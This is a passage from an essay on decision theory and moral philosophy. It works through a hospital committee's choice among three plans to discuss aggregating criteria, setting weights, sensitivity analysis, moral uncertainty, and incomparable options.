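The usual response is to give the procedure more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen took Arrow's result to show that rankings alone are not enough for satisfactory social choices. The hospital's scores also include margins, so we can calculate an overall result that we couldn't get from the rankings alone. A beats B by 3 points on benefit and 4 on consent but loses by 6 on fairness, so A is ahead by one point overall.

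Sen also proved that scores with meaningful differences are not enough unless we can compare them across people, or in our case across considerations. Suppose the committee had measured benefit from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. The plans would be the same, but A would win and C would come last, just as when the committee doubled the weight on benefit. To keep the winner from depending on an arbitrary choice of unit, the scores need a common unit, so that a point adds the same amount of moral value on every consideration.

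One objection is that choosing a common unit is itself a moral judgement. No measurement of patients or budgets could establish that a point of consent is worth a point of benefit, so the committee has to decide the hardest part of the question before it adds any scores. Some philosophers also doubt that the information needed to compare the criteria exists. Gaertner reports that Jacob Stegenga raises a similar objection to choosing between scientific theories by their simplicity, scope and other virtues. Stegenga thinks that in most interesting cases we can only rank the theories on each virtue, and we can't compare these rankings across virtues.

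I think the objection is right about where the judgement enters, but it applies to the alternatives as well. Lexical priority for benefit means that no gain in fairness can make up for any loss of benefit. The Borda count treats one place in the ranking as worth the same on every consideration, however much the options in adjacent places differ. With a weighted sum, the trade-off rates are at least explicit numbers that people can dispute. But the method can't justify those numbers, so the committee needs some other way to choose the weights.

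Grading the options requires weaker assumptions than measuring them in a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow explains that if voters grade the options instead of ranking them, ranking by the middle grade can meet all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated. If we treat the hospital's scores as grades, the middle ones are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so B wins. The committee no longer has to assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, but it must still assume that a 6 on consent is as good as a 6 on fairness. Without a shared standard, grades may contain no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies again. The middle grade also ignores much of the information in the scores. For example, B would still win if its consent score fell from 1 to 0.

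### Considerations on different types of scale

So far, every consideration has used the same type of scale. In practice, the hospital might measure benefit in years of life saved but know only that informed consent is better than presumed consent, and presumed consent better than none. Consent would then be on an ordinal scale, where only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the relative sizes of differences are also meaningful. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another.

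The type of scale limits the arithmetic we can do. If we multiply the hospital's scores instead of adding them, we get 90 for A, 48 for B and 135 for C. Doubling every benefit score doubles all three products, so the order no longer depends on the unit, but it does depend on where the scale's zero is. If the consent scale ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the products would be 270, 528 and 285, and B would rank first instead of C. Multiplication therefore makes sense only if all three scales have a true zero.

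Hedden and Nebel consider what happens when the types are mixed. We could throw away information and treat every consideration as a mere ranking, or make some up by giving numbers to the ordinal ones, for example with Borda points. They find the first wasteful and the second arbitrary. They also discuss an impossibility theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya. Suppose the considerations fall into two or more groups, each with its own scale, and we can't compare scores across groups. We want a procedure that:

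- ranks the options completely and transitively for any scores, including negative ones;
- looks only at the scores, and ranks an option higher if it is better on everything;
- does not reverse a verdict because of an arbitrarily small change in the scores;
- gives the same ranking after any permissible change of scale within a group.

Every such procedure lets one group of considerations settle the whole ranking and ignores the others, even as tie-breakers. (Multiplying the hospital's scores avoids this result only because they are all positive. With negative scores, two bad results would multiply to a good one.)

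If the theorem applied to moral value, a plan could be better in one respect or another, but there might be no such thing as being better overall. Hedden and Nebel look for a way to avoid this conclusion. They don't want to say that considerations share a common unit, because comparing how courageous someone is with how honest she is seems nonsensical to them. Giving up the condition about small changes would permit lexical priorities, which they find extreme in many cases.

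Hedden and Nebel instead reject the condition about changes of scale. Suppose every benefit score doubles. This could mean that the committee has started counting in half-years, or that every plan saves twice as many years. A reasonable procedure should ignore a change of unit, but it need not ignore a real change in benefit. The usual framework can't distinguish the two because it contains only numbers. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as five kilograms rather than 5. A change in quantity is always a real change, so there is no general reason to require the ranking to stay the same. This allows many ways of combining considerations, and Hedden and Nebel don't defend any one in particular.

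Hedden and Nebel illustrate this with a procedure that chooses reference amounts for some considerations, divides by them and adds the results. The hospital could use one year of life as its reference amount for benefit and assign numbers to the levels of consent. The procedure requires a rate at which benefit and consent contribute to how good a plan is overall. It does not require them to be amounts of the same thing, an idea that Hedden and Nebel found nonsensical. But choosing the reference amounts sets the rate, so the committee still has to make the moral judgement.

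### How a useless plan can change the winner

Some evaluators try to avoid choosing a unit by basing it on the available plans. They rescale each consideration so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add the scores. In the hospital's case, plan A gets 1 on benefit, 0 on fairness and 0.5 on consent. Plan B gets 0.5, 1 and 0, and plan C gets 0, 0.5 and 1. All three tie at 1.5.

Suppose someone proposes plan D, which scores 0 on benefit, 2 on fairness and 1 on consent. A, B and C all dominate D, meaning that each is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to adopt it. Nobody has a reason to adopt plan E either, which scores 3, 2 and 0. Yet adding D makes C the winner, and adding E instead makes B the winner.

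| Menu | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
| A, B, C and D | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.83 | C |
| A, B, C and E | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.50 | B |

This happens because rescaling divides each criterion's scores by the gap between the best and worst plans on that criterion. Benefit runs from 3 to 9 on the original menu, so a point of benefit adds one sixth to the rescaled score. Adding D extends the range down to 0, so a point adds only one ninth. This helps C most, because C is the weakest of the original three on benefit. Adding E widens the range of consent from 8 points to 9, which makes each point of consent count for less and hurts C, the strongest on consent. Both additions change the rate at which the evaluator trades one criterion against another, although the stated weights stay the same.

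Each of these menus still has a complete and transitive ranking, so the proof about real numbers holds. But the rankings contradict each other, since C is better than B when D is available and worse than B when E is. Someone could propose E just to make B win. The Borda count has a similar weakness, because voters can help their favorite by moving a rival to the bottom of their lists. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

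Nobody has given a reason why including a plan that saves no one on the menu should make consent or fairness count for more against benefit. The menu sometimes matters morally, as it did for the polite diner who would not take the last apple, but her reason was about taking the last of something, and the evaluator can include that in the scores.

This effect differs from the one Arrow's fifth condition excludes, though people often confuse the two. His condition concerns changes in the rankings of a fixed set of options. Arrow illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the vote, which looks more like a change in the options, and commentators have disagreed about whether he confused two conditions.

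Fixing the scales in advance prevents this. If 0 and 10 on each consideration stand for the same levels in every choice, A, B and C keep their totals of 16, 15 and 17 whatever other options are available. An evaluator that has to rescale can get the same ranking by multiplying each consideration's weight by its new range. With D included, the ranges are 9 for benefit, 6 for fairness and 8 for consent. Using these as weights gives 13 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C, each 3 less than its original total. If a later plan is better than anything the committee had in mind when it set the scale, it should score above 10, and the old scores should stay the same.

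## Setting the weights and reporting how far the verdict depends on them

Once the hospital's committee has fixed its scales, a score of 5 on consent means the same thing in every choice. The committee still has to decide how much weight a point on each criterion gets. C ranks first under equal weights, but A ranks first if the committee doubles the weight on benefit, so the choice between them depends on a weight that nobody has yet justified.

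### Asking for a trade-off rate

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. An analyst can find the weights by asking the committee about such trade-offs. Suppose she describes a plan that scores 5 on everything, then lowers its consent score to 3 and asks how high its benefit score must be to make the plan as good as before. The committee answers 6. One point of benefit then makes up for two points of consent, so benefit must have twice the weight of consent. The committee also says that one point of fairness makes up for one point of consent, so those two have equal weights. If the weights add up to 1, they are 0.5 for benefit and 0.25 each for fairness and consent. This is the same as doubling the weight on benefit, so plan A wins.

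The committee's first two answers fix all three weights, so any further question tests whether its answers are consistent. The first two imply that one point of benefit makes up for two points of fairness. If the analyst asks directly and the committee says three, no single set of weights fits all its answers, and the committee has to revise one. The analyst should also repeat a question from a different starting point. If the committee wants one extra point of benefit when the plan starts at 5 but two when it starts at 8, the benefit scores can't be added as they stand, which was the problem in Smith and Dyer's example about length and quality of life.

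### Why a weight means nothing without a range

It is quicker to ask people how important each consideration is, and analysts call the answers importance weights. But the question doesn't specify how large a difference in each consideration people should judge. Someone may rightly think that consent matters enormously and still care little about the difference between two nearly identical consent forms.

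Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how this can go wrong. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. If the analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the Cavalier gets 10 for price and wins, although the Accord is better on everything else and costs only $200 more. The buyer presumably had a much wider range of prices in mind when he said price was important.

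A swing weight avoids this by measuring how much it matters to go from the worst score to the best on a particular scale. If value rises in a straight line with the attribute, the analyst can convert the buyer's weights by multiplying each by the new range divided by the old, then rescaling them to sum to 1. In Monat's example, the weight on price falls from 0.7 to 0.179 and the Accord wins easily. The committee made the same correction when it multiplied its weights by the ranges on the menu. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) states more generally that if the weights stay the same, the ranking still depends on the scoring scales.

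People are bad at making this correction by judgement. Researchers measure how much people correct with an index that is 1 if they adjust their weights fully to the range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. According to Monat, a 1995 study by Fischer found values of 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found that swing and trade-off weights responded significantly more to the range than direct ratings did. Fischer's explanation is that people pay more attention to the range when a question makes them compare amounts of two things.

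This is a good reason to ask for trade-off rates, but a partial correction may not be enough. Monat gives the weights the car buyer would reach with an index of 0.62. Price still has a weight of 0.507, and the Cavalier still outscores the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat proposes fixing each scale in advance, from the worst value the decision-maker can imagine to the best, and then using ordinary importance weights. The hospital's scales are already fixed this way. Using swing weights on a fixed scale would not count the range twice, contrary to Monat's suspicion, as long as the analyst asks about the swing from 0 to 10 on that same scale, because that is the swing the weight multiplies. An importance rating, by contrast, is reliable only if the people giving it have the ends of the scale in mind, which the analyst can't easily check.

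### Finding the switch point

Decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, as Danielson, in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, observes. Suppose the committee withdraws its earlier answers and agrees only that fairness and consent matter equally, and that benefit should have between 0.30 and 0.45 of the total weight. It can then calculate the result for every weight instead of choosing one. Let w be the weight on benefit, so that fairness and consent get (1 − w)/2 each:

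- A totals 9w + 7(1 − w)/2 = 3.5 + 5.5w
- B totals 6w + 9(1 − w)/2 = 4.5 + 1.5w
- C totals 3w + 14(1 − w)/2 = 7 − 4w

| Weight on benefit | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.15 | 4.95 | 5.80 | C |
| 0.37 | 5.54 | 5.06 | 5.52 | A |
| 0.45 | 5.98 | 5.18 | 5.20 | A |
| 0.50 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 5.00 | A |

A and C tie when 3.5 + 5.5w = 7 − 4w, so w is about 0.37. C wins below this switch point and A wins above it. B never wins, because it beats A only if w is below 0.25 and beats C only if w is above 0.45.

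Moving from C to A gains six points of benefit but loses three points of fairness and four of consent. At the switch point, the gain and the losses count equally. The committee therefore has to decide whether six points of benefit are worth more than seven points of fairness and consent combined, which is probably easier to discuss than whether w should be 0.36 or 0.38.

The value function gives exact values at every weight, but the verdict is unsettled because the committee's range includes weights on both sides of 0.37. A ranks first over slightly more of the range than C does. This would make A more likely to be the better plan only if every weight in the range were equally likely to be right, and the committee has no reason to think they are. It can be more confident that B is the worst plan, since B ranks last throughout the range.

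Even that depends on giving fairness and consent equal weights. With weights of 0.37 on benefit, 0.37 on fairness and 0.26 on consent, B wins with 5.44, against 5.37 for A and 5.30 for C. An auditor should therefore vary all the weights, including those nobody has disputed. INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, lists doing no such sensitivity analysis among the mistakes in trade-off studies.

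Suppose the committee knows even less, only that benefit weighs at least as much as fairness, and fairness at least as much as consent. Then any of the plans could win. A wins if benefit has all the weight, B wins if benefit and fairness have half each, and C wins if all three weights are equal. Danielson surveys methods that produce "surrogate" weights from such limited information. A common one averages the extreme cases, which here are the three just listed, and gives weights of 0.61 for benefit, 0.28 for fairness and 0.11 for consent. A then scores 6.61, B 6.00 and C 4.22. A's lead comes from the decision to average, since the committee's information did not favour any plan.

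### When the facts are uncertain

So far the scores have been certain. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 again, but A's benefit depends on a new treatment that may not work. Its benefit score is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 2 otherwise. A's total is then either 6.25 or 2.75. The usual method is to multiply each possible total by its probability and add the results, which gives the expected value:

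0.7 × 6.25 + 0.3 × 2.75 = 5.20

B's total is still 5.25, so B is the better choice. A has a 70% chance of turning out best, but its total is lower because it does so badly if the treatment fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a more extreme case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve it without fully curing it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe the first drug, although she knows for certain that it is not the best of the three.

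Probabilities have switch points too. A beats B if the treatment's chance of success is above about 0.714, so an estimate of 0.70 is very close to the switch point. The committee might do better to learn more before choosing. If it could find out whether the treatment works, it would adopt A if so and B if not, for an expected value of 0.7 × 6.25 + 0.3 × 5.25 = 5.95, which is 0.70 more than it can get by choosing now.

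Expected value also involves an assumption about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an outcome twice as good need not count twice as much in the calculation. To be more cautious, the committee could take the square root of each total before averaging. This wouldn't change the ranking of plans whose results are certain, because a larger number has a larger square root. But the treatment would then need about a 75% chance of success, instead of 71%, for A to win.

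A second source of doubt sometimes makes the verdict more settled. With the uncertain treatment, A's expected benefit is 6.9 and its total is 3.5 + 3.4w, where w is the weight on benefit. C now wins when w is below about 0.455, B wins from there to about 0.526, and A wins above that. The committee no longer has to agree on the weight, because C comes first throughout its range of 0.30 to 0.45, although C's lead over B is only 0.025 at the top of that range.

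### When the moral theory is uncertain

The committee's members may also be unsure which basic moral principles are true. Some philosophers think this makes no difference to what someone ought to do. Elizabeth Harman, for example, argues that if this uncertainty mattered, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, which she thinks it isn't. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues instead that what it is rational for someone to do depends on what she believes about the value of her options, and that she sometimes has to hedge between moral theories.

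The simplest way to take moral uncertainty into account is to follow the theory one finds most probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a problem with this rule. If someone is 51% sure that the animals of a certain species have no moral standing, the rule permits her to inflict massive harm on them for a tiny benefit to a human being, because it ignores the 49% chance that doing so is a moral atrocity. The rule's verdict also depends on how she counts theories. If she treats every slightly different version of a view as a separate theory, the most probable one might have a probability below 1%, and she would still have to follow it.

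The most influential alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or expected moral value. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains that this treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives every option a value. The evaluator multiplies that value by its credence in the theory (how probable it thinks the theory is), then adds up the results for each option. The paper objects that a theory with very low credence can dominate the result. For example, if the committee has 1% credence in a theory that gives plan B a value of −1,000, that theory alone takes 10 points off B's total.

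Even without such extreme theories, we can't assume that totals from different theories share a scale. Probabilities work for the hospital's treatment because both possible totals are on the same scale. In "Against Moral Hedging" (2015), the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen offered a counterexample to maximising expected moral value. He argued that this approach fails because it relies on the false assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

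The hospital example shows how much can depend on these comparisons. Suppose A has its original benefit score of 9 and the committee has equal credence in two theories. One gives benefit a weight of 0.30 and the other gives it 0.45, and both divide the rest equally between fairness and consent. C is better than A by 0.65 in the first theory, and A is better than C by about 0.78 in the second, so the average favours A. But this result depends on making the weights in each theory add up to 1, which was only a convenience. We could instead assume that a point of benefit is worth the same in both theories, and so divide the first theory's totals by 0.30 and the second's by 0.45. Each theory's ranking stays the same, but the average now favours C.

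| What is equal in both theories | C's lead in the first theory | A's lead in the second theory | Winner on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.65 | 0.78 | A |
| Value of a point of benefit | 2.17 | 1.72 | C |
| Value of a point of consent | 1.86 | 2.82 | A |
| Gap between best and worst plan | 0.76 | 0.97 | A |

Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose between such comparisons, one of which is to look for common ground. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does, so it is natural to treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value. This doesn't settle the hospital's problem, because both theories value benefit and consent. C ranks highest if we hold the value of benefit fixed, and A does if we hold the value of consent fixed.

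Another approach gives every theory equal influence by making the gap between its best and worst options the same size. When applied to one choice at a time, this has the same fault as rescaling scores to the menu, and it can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory she finds plausible. Equalising the variance of each theory's values over all possible options avoids some of these problems, but it requires deciding how much weight to give each of infinitely many options. Others think that all moral theories use one universal scale. A critic can reply that two theories might rank everything identically and differ only in their position on this scale, and it is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other.

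Tarsney thinks the comparison should depend on the content of the theories, including the reasons behind their values. If the committee's members agree about how much patients' recovery matters, and are unsure only about the importance of fairness and consent, they have a reason to hold the value of benefit fixed, and C wins. If they are unsure only about benefit, A wins. But they may be unsure about benefit and the other criteria at once, and this approach is harder to apply to theories with very little in common.

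### When credences depend on the action

Everything so far assumes that a theory has the same credence whichever option the evaluator is considering. Szabo and Modgil (2026) drop this assumption in *Accounting for Context*. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics may need if a military blockade continues, and the right contains an unconscious patient.

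The robot's designers have a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences and gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. They have a credence of 0.4 in a two-level theory, which evaluates acts by moral rules where it has them and by consequences where it doesn't. It gives the left room 4 and the right room 3. Both theories rank the left room higher, and so does the credence-weighted average, by 2.2 to 1.2. When the credences are the same for every option, an option that every theory ranks higher always has the higher average, because every term in its sum is larger.

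Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should reflect the circumstances. A robot with little computing power can't predict consequences well, so it should rely less on theories that need such predictions. They multiply each credence by a factor for how reliable the theory is about the action in question, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories depend on the same sort of prediction and get a factor of 0.1, so after rescaling the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4 and the total is still 2.2. For the right room, act utilitarianism gets 0.1, but the two-level theory only requires applying a rule about saving lives, so it gets 1. Its credence rises to about 0.87 and the right room's total rises to 2.61, so the robot goes to the right room even though both theories rank the left room higher.

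Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, can violate unanimity in this way. They don't consider this a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups is reversed when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher rate in four of the six largest departments. Their overall rate was lower mainly because they were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

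The comparison is not entirely convincing. The adjustment was meant to allow for unreliable predictions, but it doesn't lower the left room's total, even though both theories' scores for that room depend on such predictions. The right room wins because the theory that gave it 0 loses most of its influence there. If the robot doubts its forecast about the blockade, it could assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and recalculate each theory's scores, as the committee did with the uncertain treatment. Both theories might then favour the right room, in which case there would be no unanimous judgement to overrule. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents should use their formulas to adjust credences.

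An auditor should check for the same effect in an ordinary weighted sum. If a program gives consent a different weight for each plan, a plan can lose to one that is worse on every consideration, even though every plan still gets one number and the ranking is complete and transitive.

### Whether the evaluator has to vary its verdicts

An evaluator can be unsure of its weights without recommending A on some days and C on others. The committee can try different weights and see how the totals change, which shows how far the verdict depends on the weights. It can then give the same conditional report every day: C is best if six points of benefit are worth less than seven points of fairness and consent, and A is best if they are worth more.

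Acting at random would add a new problem, because patients in identical situations would get different treatment for no reason anyone could give them. If the hospital drew a weight between 0.30 and 0.45 each month, with every weight equally likely, it would adopt C a little under half the time and A the rest. If changing plans cost money, the hospital could also pay to move from A to C and then pay again to move back, much like the stamp collector with circular preferences.

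The committee could instead choose one set of weights. If it takes the middle of its range, 0.375, A wins by about 0.06, and the hospital can apply that weight consistently from then on. But the committee can't justify that much precision. A weight of 0.36 would have made C the winner, and nobody on the committee has an argument for 0.375 that doesn't work equally well for 0.36. The committee may still have good practical reasons to settle on a number, since the hospital has to adopt some plan. If it settles on one, it should publish the range and the switch point along with the verdict, so that patients can see that A's win depended on which weight the committee chose from the range it considered defensible.

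## Handling options that no weighting settles

The committee may have failed to justify an exact weight on benefit because it had not thought hard enough. Or there may be no exact weight to find, in which case A and C would remain unranked even after everyone had learned all the facts and finished thinking. These situations call for different responses but are hard to tell apart, because they feel much the same to the person choosing.

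### Lacking a unit and lacking a comparison

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. The word comes from Greek mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit, although the diagonal is longer. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends distinguishing the two terms, but many philosophers use them interchangeably.

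A choice can be easy even when no unit measures the options. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives the example of a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement. No unit measures what each adds to someone's well-being, but the achievement obviously adds more. So the lack of a natural unit for benefit and consent does not by itself show that plans A and C are incomparable.

Options also have to be compared in some particular respect. Two careers might be incomparable with respect to the sense of purpose they give but easy to rank by financial security. The hospital is comparing the overall moral value of its plans.

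### The small-improvement argument

If neither plan seems better, the small-improvement argument can test whether they are tied. Suppose plan A+ is the same as A but has clearer consent forms, so it scores 6 on consent instead of 5.

1. Neither A nor C seems better than the other.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ still does not seem better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would be better than C.
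5. So A and C are not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce credited an older version, about preferences, to Howard Raiffa in 1958.

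No single value function can agree with all three judgements. Suppose v is such a function. Neither A nor C is better, so v(A) = v(C). A+ is better than A, so v(A+) > v(A). Then v(A+) > v(C), which ranks A+ above C and contradicts the third judgement.

A function can still agree with every ranking the committee does make. With a weight of 0.40 on benefit, A+ beats A, and both A and C beat B. But this function also ranks A above C, a comparison the committee never made, and an auditor who saw only the totals would think the committee had made it.

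The conclusion is about how things are, but the first and third steps are only about how things seem. The four main explanations of such cases differ on what makes things seem that way.

### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one plan is better, or they are exactly equal, and the committee can't tell which. Donald Regan holds that for any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are equal. The third judgement is then unsurprising, because someone who can't tell which of two plans is better often still can't tell after a small change to one of them. If this is right, a correct value function exists, and the evaluator should treat the weights like any other unknown quantity, by looking for evidence and assigning probabilities.

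Chang replies with a case in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant. You are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. To allow for a margin of error in your judgement, Chang adds more cream if the first improvement falls within that margin.

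However, the smallest difference we can notice may depend on which options we compare. A slice of pie is easy to compare with the same slice plus cream, and much harder to compare with sorbet. An improvement large enough to notice in the first comparison might be too small to settle the second. The example makes it less plausible that ignorance explains every such case, but doesn't rule it out.

John Broome thinks that these comparisons are vague, so that it is neither true nor false that A is better than C. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he compares them to pairs of colours where neither seems redder, yet the two don't seem equally red. Suppose we hold C fixed and rank versions of A by how good their consent procedures are. C is better than the versions at the bottom of the ranking and worse than those at the top, but for some versions in between, neither option seems better.

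An earlier argument by Broome relies on his collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that C is better than some version of A, and not false that this version is better than C, then this version is better than C. Suppose that throughout the zone it is simply false that either plan is better. The upper edge of the zone is presumably blurred, so for some version it is false that C is better, and neither true nor false that the version is better. The principle then makes it true that this version is better, which contradicts its being neither true nor false. So the zone either has perfectly sharp edges or is vague throughout, and sharp edges are hard to believe in.

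*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls the principle dubious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also doubts the argument and offers a formal model that allows both vague and incomparable pairs. But the vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson instead defends the view on the ground that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. This explanation is also economical, because we already know that evaluative words are vague.

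If Broome is right, each defensible weight is one way of making "better" precise, and the committee may pick one by stipulation. Chang objects that we can stipulate whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, but shouldn't settle where to place a foster child that way. Broome can reply that a vague question may still be important, and he has argued that the zone of vagueness may be wide.

### Incomparability and parity

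On Raz's account, it is false that A is better than C, false that C is better than A, and false that they are equal. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, calls this the standard account and contrasts it with Broome's. Raz thinks some relationships depend on incomparability. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason.

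An evaluator that accepted this account would stop looking for the correct weight, but it would still need a rule about what to permit. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two such rules. An optimiser permits an option only if it is at least as good as every other, so it could permit neither A nor C, and the hospital would face a dilemma. A maximiser, in Sen's sense, permits any option that is not worse than any other option, so it would permit both, and the hospital could choose either.

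Chang denies that a choice between incomparable options can be rational. People sometimes struggle with a decision and conclude that they had most reason to choose as they did, and she argues that they couldn't be right about this if the options were incomparable. Raz answers that merely wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and if it isn't, bringing it in changes the question. But Chang takes these conclusions at face value, and someone who has just chosen a career has an obvious motive for thinking they had most reason to choose it.

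Chang's own explanation is parity. She starts from the difference in value between two options, which can have a size and can favour one of them.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | More than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |

Chang's best-known argument that such options are comparable concerns Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that it would be odd to call them equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in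 the series, including Michelangelo.

Critics have questioned this argument, which resembles the puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains clearly does. If the boundary of comparability is vague, a series of small steps can cross it without any single step standing out as the one that does.

Włodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of preferences. One option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. This definition makes parity less mysterious and suggests a way to represent it.

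### Using a set of value functions

The usual formal substitute for one value function is a set of such functions. Option X ranks above option Y only if every function in the set gives X a higher value, and the two are equal only if every function gives them the same value. Otherwise they are unranked.

The hospital's set could contain one function for each weight on benefit from 0.30 to 0.45, with the rest split equally between fairness and consent. B still comes last at every weight, but the order of A and C differs between functions. The table gives totals at the two ends of the range and adds a compromise, plan F.

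| Plan | Benefit, fairness, consent | Total at 0.30 | Total at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2, 5 | 5.15 | 5.98 |
| A+ | 9, 2, 6 | 5.50 | 6.25 |
| C | 3, 5, 9 | 5.80 | 5.20 |
| F | 6, 5, 5 | 5.30 | 5.45 |

All the functions rank A+ above A, but they still disagree about A+ and C, so the set reproduces all three judgements in the small-improvement argument. With a bigger improvement, such as raising A's consent score to 7, A would rank above C at every weight in the range.

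The set's ranking has no cycles, because if every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every function also ranks X above Z. But being unranked is not transitive. For example, A+ is unranked against C, and C is unranked against A, although A+ is better than A.

Whether Plan F is permitted depends on which test we choose. F beats A at 0.30 and C at 0.45, so neither is better than F throughout the range, and Sen's rule therefore permits F. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, on which an option must be best by at least one of the standards. If the standards are the functions in the set, F fails, because A or C beats it at every weight. Averaging the functions wouldn't help F, since an average of weights in the range is another weight in the range.

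A set like this can represent ignorance, vagueness or permissible preferences, and which one it represents can't be told from the arithmetic. The builder has to decide, because assigning probabilities to the functions makes sense only if one of them might be correct. The builder also has to justify the ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.37 instead of 0.30, every function would rank A above C and the hard choice would disappear.

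### Swapping down to something worse

An evaluator that may pick freely among unranked options can end up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose the hospital has adopted A+. It may switch to C, because the two are unranked, and later from C to A for the same reason. Every function in the set ranks A below A+. Patients have lost a point of consent and gained nothing. With a further series of slightly worse plans, the hospital could keep switching to worse ones.

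The stamp collector with circular preferences also lost out through a series of swaps, but she preferred each new stamp to the one she had. The hospital is allowed to make both swaps but has no reason to make either. That permission is enough to raise the objection, because a set of rules that permits every step of a pointless loss seems incomplete.

The hospital can avoid the loss by remembering which plans it has given up and refusing any plan that is worse than one of them. It may still change from A+ to C, but it must then turn down A, because A is worse than A+. A program that keeps no record of its earlier choices can't follow this rule, however good its value functions are.

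Although A+ is no longer available, it still matters to the choice between A and C, because the hospital is responsible for the whole series of choices and can see that the series would leave its patients worse off for no reason. An auditor should expect this rule to produce different verdicts on the same menu, depending on what came before.

The hospital could also keep its present plan unless another is better. Every swap would then be an improvement, so no series of swaps could leave it with a worse plan than it started with. But this rule favours whichever plan the hospital happened to adopt first. Others argue that people who constantly switch misunderstand what makes the options worth choosing, since a career, for example, goes well only if one sticks to it. This argument is less helpful for choices that need no continued effort.

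Chang proposes that a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, which gives her a new reason to stay with it. Anders Herlitz objects that theories that add a second step like this can violate a plausible condition, roughly that a permitted option should remain permitted when other options drop out. He argues that these theories, too, can allow a series of swaps that leaves a person worse off, although extra conditions on the second step might prevent this.

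### Machines that recognise hard choices

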